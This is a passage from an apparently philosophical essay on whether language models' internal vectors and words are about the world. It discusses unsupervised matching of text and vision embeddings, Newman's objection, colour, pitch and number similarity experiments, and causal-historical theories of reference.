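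Jha and colleagues then used one of the translations into CLIP's space to search for photographs. When they translated a caption's vector from a text-only model, the right photograph ranked in the top 16 of 5,000 in 23% of cases, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption vectors. This comes closer to connecting text with things, but CLIP had already learned from captions which words go with which pictures. Otherwise, these experiments match text with text. They show that people's descriptions have a very stable structure, which is Søgaard's starting point, but not whether the things described have it too.

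### Words matched with colours and pictures

For colour, the closest parallel to Søgaard's radio is a study by Genji Kawakita and colleagues (2024). They collected similarity ratings for 93 colours from people and two GPT models, then matched the models' ratings to people's by the Gromov–Wasserstein method, without using labels to identify the colours. GPT-4's ratings matched closely with those of people who have typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's matched less closely. This is a more demanding test than correlating ratings for labelled colours, because the method could have paired the colours in any way. But the models' ratings were answers to questions, so they don't show how the models' internal vectors are arranged.

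Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match words with pictures. They represented each category, such as "cat" or "airplane", by two vectors, one averaged from its images in a vision model and the other from short descriptions in a language model. They then hid which image vector belonged with which text vector. Ten categories can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, few enough to check them all. With DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, the best-scoring pairing was 80% correct on one set of ten categories and 100% correct on another, compared with 10% for random guessing.

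The true pairing often had the best score, but a search that stopped too early could get most pairs wrong. In a comparison of search methods on ten categories, those that always found the best (lowest) score, which averaged 0.32, recovered every pair. Two faster methods stopped at pairings with average scores of 0.55 and 1.31 and recovered only 38% and 34% of the pairs. Schnaus and colleagues also found that the more they shuffled the correct pairing, the worse the similarities agreed. Brett Roads and Bradley Love had found the same pattern in 2020 for concepts learned from text and from images. But the pattern also appeared in vision and language networks with random weights, so some of the agreement must come from the images and descriptions rather than from what the models learned.

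The method did worse with more categories. Schnaus and colleagues found sets of up to about 40 categories that it could match accurately, but they used the true pairing to choose sets that would match well. Their result shows that such sets exist, but it is little evidence of how well the method would work on an arbitrary vocabulary.

Zhao and colleagues tested larger sets by having the algorithm compare each similarity's rank among all the similarities in the same model, instead of its value. Cats might be more similar to dogs than to airplanes in both a vision model and a language model, even if the similarity values differ. They proved that if every pair of categories has the same rank in both models, with no ties, the true pairing gets the best score. The table shows the share of correct matches for one combination of models, using the most accurate search method.

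| Categories | Comparing similarities | Comparing ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77% | 98% |
| 70 | 42% | 91% |
| 100 | 15% | 79% |

The dataset has exactly 100 categories, so easy ones could not be selected for the last row. These figures need some caution, partly because the vision model was CLIP, which had already been trained on captions. The paper's text also gives a much lower range, about 30% to 60%, for 100 categories across several vision models. On chest X-rays, comparing ranks gave between 23% and 65%, depending on the vision model. The proof also requires perfect agreement in order, but BERT and human vision agreed only loosely in the colour study by Abdou and colleagues.

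All of these tests also started from pictures that people had sorted into categories. In one experiment, Schnaus and colleagues let an algorithm group the pictures instead. It then matched at most 51% of the pictures to the right word, again compared with 10% for guessing. That is a success with very little help, although the researchers still supplied the ten words.

### Are text and images converging?

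Søgaard noticed that larger language models matched his vision model better, and suggested that with enough data language and vision models might converge completely. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a more general version, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which models of text and images approach a shared representation of reality as they grow. If that were true, the remaining mismatch would eventually disappear, along with most of the near-ties.

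Recent evidence makes this less likely. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that better language models tend to match vision models more closely, but that this trend levels off among recent models. The measured match also falls as researchers compare more items, because models that match on a few hundred items may differ on the finer distinctions among many more. Longer and richer captions improve the match up to a point, then stop helping. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, go further and argue that no linear map can align current vision and language representations. They trace the problem to the data and expect it to persist however large the models become.

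*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) argues that the way language models learn limits how well their representations match those of vision models. It contains a theorem about models that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. If text and images are two renderings of one world, and the paired views in each correspond to the same states of that world, then the text model and the image model end up with the same representation up to a rotation. A text encoder trained this way matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did.

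These papers disagree about whether text and images carry enough of the same information. For many words they plainly don't; "freedom of speech", for example, has no typical picture. The theorem also leaves a rotation undetermined, and Syrota and colleagues note that finding it without labels is hard when training spreads the vectors evenly in all directions. Søgaard's phrase "nearly isomorphic" therefore allows for a mismatch that current models aren't closing just by getting bigger. His argument doesn't require an exact match for every word, but it does require the mismatch to be small compared with the differences between the things he wants to tell apart.

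### What a successful match shows

When a blind search recovers most of the true pairs, the two structures can't have many symmetries or near-symmetries, because otherwise the search would have returned a different pairing. The comparisons with labelled pairs did not show whether trillions of other pairings fitted as well. A blind match shows that hardly any do, at least for these items.

Newman's result allows for matching words to things from structure, because his construction fixes the relation on only one side. Once we have a candidate domain and a relation on it, the pairing of words with things need not be arbitrary. On this point, Søgaard has a good reply to anyone who says that structure does not determine the pairing.

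Whether words can be matched to things from structure alone depends on how rich the relations are. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) examines a model that had learned to add numbers in two languages, using arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The model used almost the same region of its activation space for both languages, but it didn't give matching numbers the same directions. Addition alone can't determine which number is which. On a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, doubling every number turns 1 + 3 = 4 into 2 + 1 = 3, which is also correct. Multiplying by 3 or 4 works too, so addition on this clock has four symmetries, counting the one that changes nothing. If we add the relation "is one more than", only the symmetry that changes nothing remains. The paper proposes that words in different languages are more likely to align when further relations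 rule out such alternatives, and its results fit this pattern. Similarly, in the example of the three towns, "has more people than" ruled out a swap that "is north of" allowed.

### Where does the second domain come from?

In each of these experiments, the researchers gave the algorithm two sets of items and a measure of distance for each. Conneau and colleagues supplied a second language, Schnaus and colleagues supplied ten groups of pictures and a vision model to compare them, and Søgaard's radio has its camera. The algorithms did not have to determine that words should be matched with colours rather than sounds, or that colours should be measured by how different they look rather than by wavelength. The octopus has only the messages that pass through the cable, with no second set of items to match them to.

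Extending the search to many candidate domains and keeping the one that fits best cannot reliably identify the true domain, because Newman's construction always produces another that fits at least as well. The villagers' words matched the bus stops with a score of 3. If we take any four objects from a drawer, pair them with the words in any way, and define the "distance" between two objects as the distance between their words, the score is zero, which is a better fit than the bus stops.

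Nobody would take the drawer seriously, because we made up its "distance" relation to fit. To exclude it, though, we have to say which domains and relations are allowed, and that restriction can't come from the score. The replies to Newman ran into the same difficulty, and a better search algorithm doesn't remove it. The experiments do show that the remaining problem is narrower than it looked, because an account of content doesn't have to connect every word to its object one by one. If something other than structure picked out the right domain and the right relation on it, structure could do much of the remaining matching.

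### Finding a pairing and being about something

An algorithm could match the host's seating plan perfectly with the six strangers across town, but the plan would still not be about them. Finding a pairing between two structures does not show that one represents the other.

A structure can also have determinate content that nobody could recover from the structure alone. When the bus stops were at 0, 1, 3 and 4, no algorithm could determine from the distances whether *ba* meant the school or the mill, but it still meant only one of them, because of how the villagers used the word.

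Søgaard claims that the statistics of text are enough to establish what words refer to, but "establish" can mean either finding out what a word refers to or making it refer to that. The translation experiments support only the first reading. Italian speakers settled what "cane" refers to long before anyone trained a model on Italian text, so pairing it with "dog" uncovers a fact that already existed. The same is true when a scholar deciphers an ancient script by its patterns. Such discoveries are often good evidence of content when we already know there is some to find, but we can't assume this about the vectors inside a language model, because that is what Bender and Koller deny.

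Søgaard can reply that the first reading is the one that matters against Bender and Koller. They claimed that a system trained on form could not learn meaning even in principle, and learning is a kind of finding out. English words already refer to things, thanks to their speakers, so the octopus only has to discover that reference, not create it. In a second version of their thought experiment, Bender and Koller gave the system a large collection of photographs with nothing to connect them to the text, and they still expected it to fail. Because that version includes the second domain, Søgaard can't be accused of adding it. Blind matching has succeeded with ten categories and, less certainly, with a good part of a hundred, so their claim that this is impossible in principle looks wrong.

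He can also say that the domain in his example isn't arbitrary. The camera belongs to the radio, and light from coloured things changes its state. After the matching, the radio could react to the word "yellow" when yellow light reaches it, and could be wrong if the light were green, which is much more like reference than a perfect fit with the contents of a drawer.

This is the best form of the argument, and it also shows that text lacks the causal connection with coloured things that the camera gives the radio. The engineer who installed the camera also decided which domain the words would be matched with. The radio learned only the pattern from talk. A text-only model has that pattern but no camera, so its vectors are matched to colours only once a researcher brings the colours in. If anything makes the vectors about colours before then, it must be how the model got its structure or what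 the model does with that structure.

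## Does passing through human descriptions narrow down the target?

A text-only model gets its structure from people who chose what to write about. Newman's construction, by contrast, uses a relation picked only because it fits. So the people who wrote the text might supply the restriction on relations that Russell couldn't. The argument for this has four steps.

1. Newman's construction needs every set of pairs to count as a relation.
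2. People write about very few of these relations. They write about the ones they notice and have words for, such as "north of", "warmer than" and "the capital of".
3. Training fits a model to what people write, so the relations among its vectors come from the relations people wrote about.
4. When the vectors match something in the world, the match therefore involves relations that people picked out, and not one that somebody made up to fit.

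The restriction in step 2 is severe. Ten towns form 100 ordered pairs, counting each town with itself, and a relation can include or exclude each pair. Newman's construction can therefore use any of 2¹⁰⁰ relations, or about 10³⁰. If people had words for a million relations between towns, they would have named fewer than one in 10²⁴ of these. Carnap and Lewis wanted a similar restriction, but Carnap needed a special notion of "founded" relations and Lewis one of "natural" relations. This argument relies only on the fact that people write about some relations and ignore the rest.

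A colour experiment supports step 3. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave GPT-4 codes for 330 standard colours and asked it to choose a name for each from a list of 15, once in English and once in Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4's most frequent choice was *siniy* for 18 of the colours and *goluboy* for 33. Among 51 native Russian speakers, the figures were 29 and 26. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers and 0.54 against Russian speakers. Different groups of English speakers agreed with each other at about 0.75. The colour codes were the same in both languages, so they alone can't explain why GPT-4's answers differed. It had picked up distinctions that Russian speakers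 make and English speakers mostly don't.

### A choice that leaves no mark on the pattern

Suppose a surveyor lists the heights of six hills, and a clerk copies the numbers but not the heading. The clerk's sheet has these numbers because the surveyor chose to measure height rather than something else. But the sheet would match the prices of six bicycles just as well if the numbers were the same.

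The same is true of a language model. A random number generator could, by an enormous fluke, produce exactly the weights that training produces. The vectors would be the same and would resemble the world in the same ways, although nobody had selected anything. The describers' selection explains the resemblance but isn't part of it, so Step 4 doesn't follow from the resemblance alone.

A defender of the argument can answer that the selection needn't be part of the resemblance. A model's origin is as much a fact about it as the distances among its vectors. Similarly, the clerk's sheet is a copy of a list of heights, whatever the bicycles cost. Lewis gave a similar reply to Putnam's charge that any constraint is "just more theory", arguing that a constraint has to hold but need not be stated in the theory.

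This answer seems right, but it gives up the idea that resemblance alone makes a model's features about the world. Their history would matter too, which concedes Newman's point that Russell needed something besides structure. The surveyor also knew what height was, while the clerk may not have. People can specify "north of" because they can use a compass, but a model receives only the pattern of their sentences. The defender still has to explain how copying could pass on which relation the pattern belongs to.

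### More descriptions, more structure

Besides recording where towns are, text contains dictionary definitions, geography lessons and accounts of people using compasses. One might hope that a model with enough of this material could work out which relation "north of" is.

However, a model acquires human descriptions as further structure, and Newman's construction applies to the old and new structure together. Suppose a model has vectors for Aberdeen, Leeds and Dover, and more text adds three letter-writers. Ann writes about Aberdeen, Bob about Leeds and Carol about Dover. The model now has six items and an extra relation, "writes about". We can still reassign the name of each town to the next town, as in Putnam's argument, and leave the people's names unchanged. "Writes about" then has to relate Ann to Leeds, Bob to Dover and Carol to Aberdeen. These pairs also form a relation, so the structure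 is unchanged. If we also let people's names refer to towns and towns' names refer to people, the extra descriptions raise the number of ways to pair names with things from 3! = 6 to 6! = 720.

The best reply is that nobody notices or names the relation that holds only between Ann and Leeds, Bob and Dover, and Carol and Aberdeen. If every phrase must stand for a relation people do notice, each new description adds a condition that a pairing must meet. How many pairings this rules out depends on the number of items, and with three towns it may rule out none. The table again moves each name to the next town, so "Aberdeen" stands for Leeds, "Leeds" for Dover and "Dover" for Aberdeen.

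| Phrase | Usual order | Order after the move | Familiar relation with that order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is north of" | Aberdeen, Leeds, Dover | Leeds, Dover, Aberdeen | comes later in the alphabet than |
| "has more people than" | Leeds, Aberdeen, Dover | Dover, Leeds, Aberdeen | is south of |
| "comes earlier in the alphabet than" | Aberdeen, Dover, Leeds | Leeds, Aberdeen, Dover | has more people than |

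Each phrase still stands for a different relation that people notice. The other pairings work too, because these three relations and their opposites cover all six possible orders. Lewis could object that alphabetical order is not a natural relation among towns. But the argument from the describers can't exclude it on those grounds, since people often put towns in alphabetical order.

A coincidence like this becomes very unlikely with more towns and more phrases, so descriptions can narrow down the target a great deal. But they do this only if something already limits the phrases to relations that people notice. That limit would have to come from what the describers did, not from more sentences about them.

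### Things, judgements and words

Even a strict limit leaves more than one relation for a model to match. When people write about how far apart cities are, for example, they rely on how far apart they think the cities are. They also mention some cities together more often than others. A model's vectors might therefore represent the actual distances, people's judgements of them, or how often the cities are mentioned together. Nobody made up any of these relations to fit the vectors, and all three are part of the process that produced the text.

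Williams's by-product argument shows why resemblance has trouble choosing among them. Suppose a pairing *f* of vectors with words is an isomorphism, so that the relation M among the vectors matches a relation T among the words. Suppose a pairing *g* of words with things is an isomorphism too, so that T matches a relation W among the things. Then for any two vectors *x* and *y*:

M(*x*, *y*) holds if and only if T(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) holds, which it does if and only if W(*g*(*f*(*x*)), *g*(*f*(*y*))) holds.

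Applying *f* and then *g* therefore gives an isomorphism between the vectors and the things. As Williams says of colour terms, a model may rely only on its match with the way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy". It would then match the colours as a side effect, because the way people use the words matches the colours.

Real text can come close to this. Karkada and colleagues found that the names of two months co-occur less the farther apart the months are in the year. If only that distance affected co-occurrence, ranking pairs of months by how strongly their names co-occur would give the same order as ranking them by closeness in the year. No comparison of rankings could then show whether a model's vectors match the calendar or the text. Simple word-embedding models also produced curves for years and readable coordinates for places, so a model can evidently acquire such shapes from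 word statistics alone.

But a model that did represent the calendar would also match the text as a side effect. Williams concludes that the resemblance leaves open whether models represent only text, and he proposes to settle the question by altering a model's internal geometry and measuring the effect on its performance.

Matches in practice are only approximate, and an approximate match may not carry over from one link to the next. Li and colleagues suggest that because language models resemble brain responses, brain responses also resemble computer vision models "by transitivity". Suppose one set of similarities has a correlation of *r* with a second, and the second has a correlation of *s* with a third. The correlation between the first and the third can be as low as

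*rs* − √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²)).

If *r* and *s* are both 0.9, this is 0.62, so some resemblance must carry over. If both are 0.7, it is −0.02, so there may be no resemblance. A model that loosely matches text may therefore not match the world, if the text itself only loosely matches the world. Anyone who calls the model's match with the world a by-product has to show that the other two matches are strong enough, or that they fail in the same places.

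There is also a good reply to the by-product argument. If a guest photocopies the seating plan that went out of date when Ben and Cleo changed places, the photocopy matches the host's drawing perfectly and the table imperfectly. But it is still a plan of the table, and a guest who follows it to the wrong chair has been misled about the table. Similarly, a model could still represent the world, perhaps by way of text, even if it matched text better than it matched the world and matched the world only because it matched text.

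But the photocopy is a plan of the table because guests use it to find their chairs. An archivist who collects the host's drawings could keep the same photocopy as a record of what the host drew. The photocopy was made from the drawing in either case, so that fact doesn't settle whether it represents the table or the drawing.

### Is a language model only a model of its corpus?

Some writers think a language model's target is plainly its corpus, the text used to train it, because training rewards the model for predicting that text. Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, finds versions of this view in several places. Csaba Veres calls large language models "corpus models". Magnus Sahlgren wrote that earlier systems capture the meanings in the text, not those "out there in the world". Ted Chiang compared a language model to a compressed image file, a slightly blurred copy of what went into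 it. A perfect model of this kind could continue its corpus word for word from the beginning.

Grindrod replies that developers try to prevent this. A network that memorised its training text would have learned accidents of the sample and would do badly on anything new, a problem called overfitting. The developers of GPT-3, for example, used weight decay, which discourages very large weights and so keeps the model from fitting every detail. Developers also test models on tasks other than predicting the corpus, such as recognising contradictions or ungrammatical sentences, and usually try to keep the test material out of the training text. The results affect how they build the next model. BERT was originally trained partly to decide whether one sentence had followed another in the text. Researchers found that this exercise made BERT worse at tests of language comprehension, so they dropped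 it from its successor, RoBERTa. Finally, developers fine-tune many models on other data, including people's ratings of the models' answers, so the finished models no longer reflect only the original corpus.

These points refute the claim that a language model is just a copy of a particular collection of text, but they don't show that it represents anything other than text. Patterns that hold in new writing as well as old are still patterns of writing. Grindrod doesn't claim otherwise, since he wants to use language models to study a public language, meaning a community's linguistic conventions. Fine-tuning a model on raters' judgments of truth doesn't necessarily tie the model to the world either, because raters reward what they believe to be true. If they all share a mistake, training will reinforce it.

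Grindrod also relies on Michael Weisberg's account of scientific models, in which a scientist's intentions help determine what a model is a model of. The scientist decides which parts of the model stand for which parts of the target, and what to ignore, so a linguist could use a language model as a model of English, and a geographer could use the same one as a model of where cities are. This makes good sense of scientific models, but it makes the target depend on the people who study the system, and so leaves open what the vectors represent when nobody is studying them.

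### Where the three come apart

A match can favour one candidate over another only where the candidates disagree. The table gives four cases.

| Case | Things | People's judgements | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | Canberra, or Sydney among people who don't know | "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" |
| Capital of Poland, if it quietly moved to Kraków | Kraków | Warsaw | Warsaw |
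| Notes an octave (12 semitones) apart | Farther apart in frequency than notes 11 semitones apart | More alike than notes 11 semitones apart | Same letter name |
| Which of 685 and 791 is closer to 785 | 791 | 791 | 685 shares more digits with it |

The Australian case comes from Williams, who thinks it likely that "Australia" appears more often with "Sydney", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos", than with the names of their capitals. The case separates the capital relation from simple counts of which words occur together. But a language model also learns what tends to follow "The capital of Australia is", and people mostly finish that sentence with "Canberra". If a model's vectors put Australia with Canberra, that would be evidence against simple co-occurrence as the explanation, but the model could still have learned the pairing from other patterns in the text. Richer statistics of what people write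 generally follow the facts more closely, so "the text" is harder to rule out as a rival explanation than the table suggests.

In the Polish case, also from Williams, the world changes while the other two mostly stay the same. If Poland moves its capital and few people hear about it, most will go on saying and writing "Warsaw", and so will a model that nobody retrains. This is weak evidence that the model represents text, because an old atlas would also name Warsaw as the capital even though it is about Poland.

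Shared misconceptions have the same limitation. Edinburgh is slightly farther west than Bristol, although it is near Britain's east coast and Bristol is near the west. Someone who remembers only the coasts would guess the reverse. Researchers could fit a probe to the longitudes of other towns and see which of these two it places farther east. If it chose Edinburgh, the vectors would fit the guess better than the map. But people who make this guess also write text that reflects it, so judgement and text would still match. To separate judgement from text, we need things that people think but seldom write. Most people think of sheep as white, for instance, but "black sheep" is a stock phrase and "white sheep" isn't.

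For musical pitch, a model's similarity ratings can be compared with both a physical measure and human judgement. In their study of the senses, Marjieh and colleagues used 25 tones, each a semitone above the last. They collected new similarity ratings from 55 people, which could not have been in any model's training text. GPT-4's ratings of the same pairs correlated with people's at 0.92, about as high as the agreement between two halves of the human group (0.90). For people and models alike, similarity fell as the tones got farther apart, then jumped at exactly 12 semitones, which is one octave. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in GPT-3, whose ratings fit best on a spiral where each tone sits directly above the one an octave below. The models' ratings therefore follow human judgement more closely than distance in frequency.

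This result doesn't separate judgement from text, because people write a lot about octaves, and GPT-4 mentioned them when the researchers asked it to explain its ratings. It also doesn't clearly separate judgement from the physical world. Each tone in the experiment was a mixture of ten frequencies, at one to ten times the lowest. If the lowest frequency of one tone is double that of another, the two tones share five of their ten frequencies. People who hear the tones as alike may be responding to those shared frequencies. So a judgement can depart from one physical measure and still agree with another.

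Colour is harder still, because similarity in colour depends on human vision. A mixture of red and green light can look the same yellow as light of a single wavelength. If being similar in colour means looking similar to people, then the colours and people's judgements of them are hardly separate candidates. In the same study, GPT-4's ratings of 14 colours, with wavelengths from 434 to 674 nanometres, had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. Its ratings also formed the colour wheel, which brings the two ends of the spectrum together, whereas ordering by wavelength puts them furthest apart. But the researchers gave the models colour codes, which list amounts of red, green and blue for a screen, so the input already depended on how human eyes work.

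GPT-4 had also trained on images, but its advantage over the average of the other two models was about the same for colours (0.15) as for pitch (0.16). The researchers therefore attributed the improvement to better training on text. The prompts also included three human ratings as examples.

### Inside the models

In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) compared the vectors in each layer of several models with human similarity judgements of colours, tones, tastes and emotions. The match was weak in the early layers, strongest in the middle and generally weaker in the later ones, though it lasted better for emotions. Tones formed a smooth arc from low to high, which fits both the order of the frequencies and the general trend of people's judgements. Checking whether tones an octave apart are close together would help distinguish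 the two, but the researchers' two-dimensional maps can't show the spiral this would produce. They caution that a match with human judgements isn't evidence of human-like perception.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, tried to separate colour as people see it from colour as people describe it. They gave six models, one of which had also trained on images, descriptions of colours in up to ten languages, from plain ones such as "dark green" to fanciful ones such as "garden's darkest night". For each layer, they compared the similarities among the vectors with distances in CIELAB, the colour space used in the original colour study by Abdou and colleagues, and with the similarities that the same model produced for the same colours in another language. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, scores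 ranged from 0 to 0.2 for CIELAB and from 0.15 to 0.7 for other languages. The researchers concluded that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared across languages but only weakly tied to perception.

The vectors contain information about colour despite the low scores, since simple probes classified colours with 96.7% accuracy in the layers that matched CIELAB best. But the gap between the two sets of scores may exaggerate the difference between language and perception. The comparison across languages used the same model on both sides, and many of the descriptions were translations of one another, so some agreement was to be expected. A fanciful name may also reveal little about the colour. CIELAB is itself a measure of human colour vision, so the experiment compares text with human judgement rather than with physics.

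*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Scores like these depend on which layer researchers choose, how they compute a vector for each category and how they measure distance, so a difference between two scores can reflect those choices as well as the model. The chosen measure also may not mean anything psychologically.

A model's vector for a word can match readers' brain activity well without matching anything in the world. When Li and colleagues matched a model's vectors to the brain activity of people reading a Harry Potter book, "Potter" was among the words they could identify. Since Harry Potter doesn't exist, the match for this word has to involve what readers know about the character or how people write about him. Most words in the book are ordinary, so this doesn't settle what the model's other vectors represent.

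### Quantities and digits

Numbers give the clearest separation so far. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models released in 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with three measures of distance:

- the plain difference between the numbers;
- a logarithmic distance, based on the finding that people distinguish large numbers less sharply than small ones;
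- the number of digits that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other.

Apart from a tiny correction for zero, the logarithmic distance equals 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The table shows how the measures differ.

| Numbers | Plain difference | Logarithmic distance | Digit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 800 and 900 | 100 | 0.11 | 1 |
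| 785 and 685 | 100 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 785 and 791 | 6 | 0.01 | 2 |

On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, digit changes alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Replacing logarithmic distance with the plain difference lowered the combined figure to 57%. So the ratings fit a human-like sense of number better than they fit plain differences, and they also reflect how people write numbers.

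The balance shifted when the prompt labelled the numbers as strings of characters, with digit changes alone explaining 31% and logarithmic distance 41%. It shifted further when the researchers wrote the numbers in base 4, which uses only the digits 0 to 3 and is rare in ordinary text. For the larger of two Llama models, the share explained by logarithmic distance fell from 78% to 34%, while the share for digit changes rose from 11% to 37%. The model's ratings followed quantity closely only in the notation that people normally use.

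The researchers then trained two probes on the same activations from the smaller Llama model, one to predict logarithmic distance and the other to predict digit changes. They used 9,500 pairs of numbers for training and 250,000 for testing. The first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with their target, and the second's had a correlation of 0.65. Each probe also captured some of the other measure, partly because numbers close in size often share digits. The activations therefore carry at least two structures, one related to quantity and one to spelling, and a researcher can find either by choosing what the probe should predict.

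Even here, the candidates aren't completely separate. The study used logarithmic distance, which comes from psychologists' models of human judgement, instead of collecting people's ratings of the numbers. This distance depends only on the ratio between two numbers, and a ratio is as much a fact about the numbers as a difference is. 200 is twice 100, just as it is 100 more. As with the octave, human judgement departs from one relation among the things, here the difference, but follows another, the ratio.

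### Wrong about the world or right about the text

Suppose better experiments showed a model's vectors reproducing people's mistakes in detail, with Edinburgh east of Bristol and many other places equally misplaced. We could say that the model represents Britain inaccurately, or that it accurately represents what people believe about Britain or how they write about it. The measured match would be the same under either interpretation.

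The target can't be whichever candidate fits best, because a representation has to be capable of error. If best fit decided the target, a model could hardly ever be wrong, since every error about one target would be a reason to prefer another. The photocopied seating plan would count as an accurate plan of the host's drawing. More precise measurements would show how the vectors differ from the world, from people's judgements and from the text, but not which of the differences are mistakes.

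Unlike resemblance alone, the describers make it very unlikely that a detailed match between a model and the world is a coincidence, and they give us a reason to disregard the drawer of objects and the distant asteroids, which had no part in producing the text. But they don't settle the choice among the few targets that did have a part, because people's descriptions depend at once on the things, on how people understand them and on the habits of the language.

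In another experiment, Marjieh and colleagues told the models in their number study that they needed a chemical at 785 parts per million, and offered them test tubes at 685 and 791. The smaller Llama model chose the tube with the similar digits in 37% of such cases, and GPT-4o did so in 0.02%. Choosing 685 would be a good answer to a question about spelling, but it is a mistake here because the task was to get the closest concentration. We could not have learned that from the arrangement of the model's vectors.

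## Do causal links to the describers fix what is represented?

Someone who wanted to know what the clerk's six numbers were about could ask where he had copied them from. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that words get their referents in much the same way. On their view, called externalism, a word refers to a thing because a history of use connects the two, even if speakers don't know that history. If the same holds for language models, the describers make a coincidence unlikely and may also connect a model's words, and perhaps its vectors, with particular things.

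### How a history picks out a referent

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain the view with a student called Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads a single sentence about Peano, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and repeats the claim in a text message. The claim is false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. But Luke has still said something false *about Peano*, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of the same sentence, they would not have said anything about anyone.

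Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano. Kripke pictured the start of such a chain as a baptism, in which someone names a thing. Mandelkern and Linzen admit that real words often have messier origins. Sometimes reference also depends on living experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, because she uses "beech" for whatever tree the experts use it for.

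Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have said the same things about "water" and drawn the same inferences. Their words still referred to different liquids, because each community had always used the word for the liquid around it. The talk on the two planets has the same structure, so structure can't explain why the words refer to different liquids.

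A history of this kind blocks relabelling. Putnam could move each town's name to the next town without changing the truth value of any sentence, but people's use of "Aberdeen" goes back to Aberdeen. Let *h* pair each name with the town at the other end of its history. Relabelling applies *h* and then a permutation π of the towns, which gives *h* again only if π maps every town to itself. So for *n* towns, exactly one of the *n*! possible pairings matches the actual histories.

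History can therefore distinguish between pairings that fit equally well, such as the two for the bus stops at 0, 1, 3 and 4. It can also determine the right pairing when another fits better. Luke's beliefs about Peano, for example, fit Gödel better but are still about Peano. As Lewis replied to Putnam, a constraint like this has to hold, but nobody has to add it to the theory.

Even if we know which vectors correspond to Aberdeen, Leeds and Dover, Newman's objection still applies unless a causal history also connects the vectors' order to the relation it is supposed to match. The words "north of" are connected to that relation in this way, because people have long used them while looking at compasses and the sun, but nobody has ever used an order among vectors to talk about anything.

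### Do a model's words have the right history?

Sceptics often argue that a language model receives only the forms of words, and that form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in the training text have histories, and that these histories can fix what the words refer to even if the user has no access to them. Their example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and gradually learns to chat through a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. The screen is his only source of knowledge about the outside world. Most people would say that when Izzy writes about Peano, he refers to Peano, although he is as cut off from the world as a language model.

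They don't claim to have shown that models' words refer. They think that depends on whether a model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of a word traces back to the thing. Models talk much as members do, but this is only preliminary evidence that they belong. Steffen Koch goes further, arguing that models' uses of names and some other terms do inherit reference from the training text, as Rhee (2026) describes in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*.

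The main obstacle is the argument in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that words have meanings on a given occasion only because of a speaker's intentions, and that models have none of the right kind. In one of their cases, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that she has said something false, so her intention decides what "bat" means, even against her listeners' evidence. Similarly, "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but about footwear in Canadian English. A model trained on both kinds of text has causal links to both uses of "boot", so something has to determine which use applies.

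Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the reply that deference to other speakers can replace intentions. Kripke's own account gives them some support, since it requires a person who learns a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has left the old chain and started a new one.

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some intention to go along with other speakers may be necessary. They warn against making the requirement too strict, because young children use words to refer without thinking about reference or linguistic communities. They leave open whether a model can have even an implicit intention of this kind. They also concede that a model may belong to many communities, which could make its reference quite indeterminate.

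### Meaning borrowed from the training text

Perhaps a machine can produce words that refer without having any intentions of its own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the example of a photocopier. If a page of a biography falls out of its binding into a faulty copier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this derivative meaning, because the copy gets it from the original. They define basic meaning as coming only from beings with beliefs, desires and intentions.

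A language model often writes sentences that nobody has written before, so it can't simply be copying them. Lederman and Mahowald address this problem by considering simpler programs. One picks single words at random from its training text and prints them. Each word is a copy and refers as the original did, but even if the words happen to spell out "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they don't combine into a meaningful sentence. Another program takes a real sentence and replaces each name with a random one. When it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the program reliably copies the grammar of the original sentence as well as individual words.

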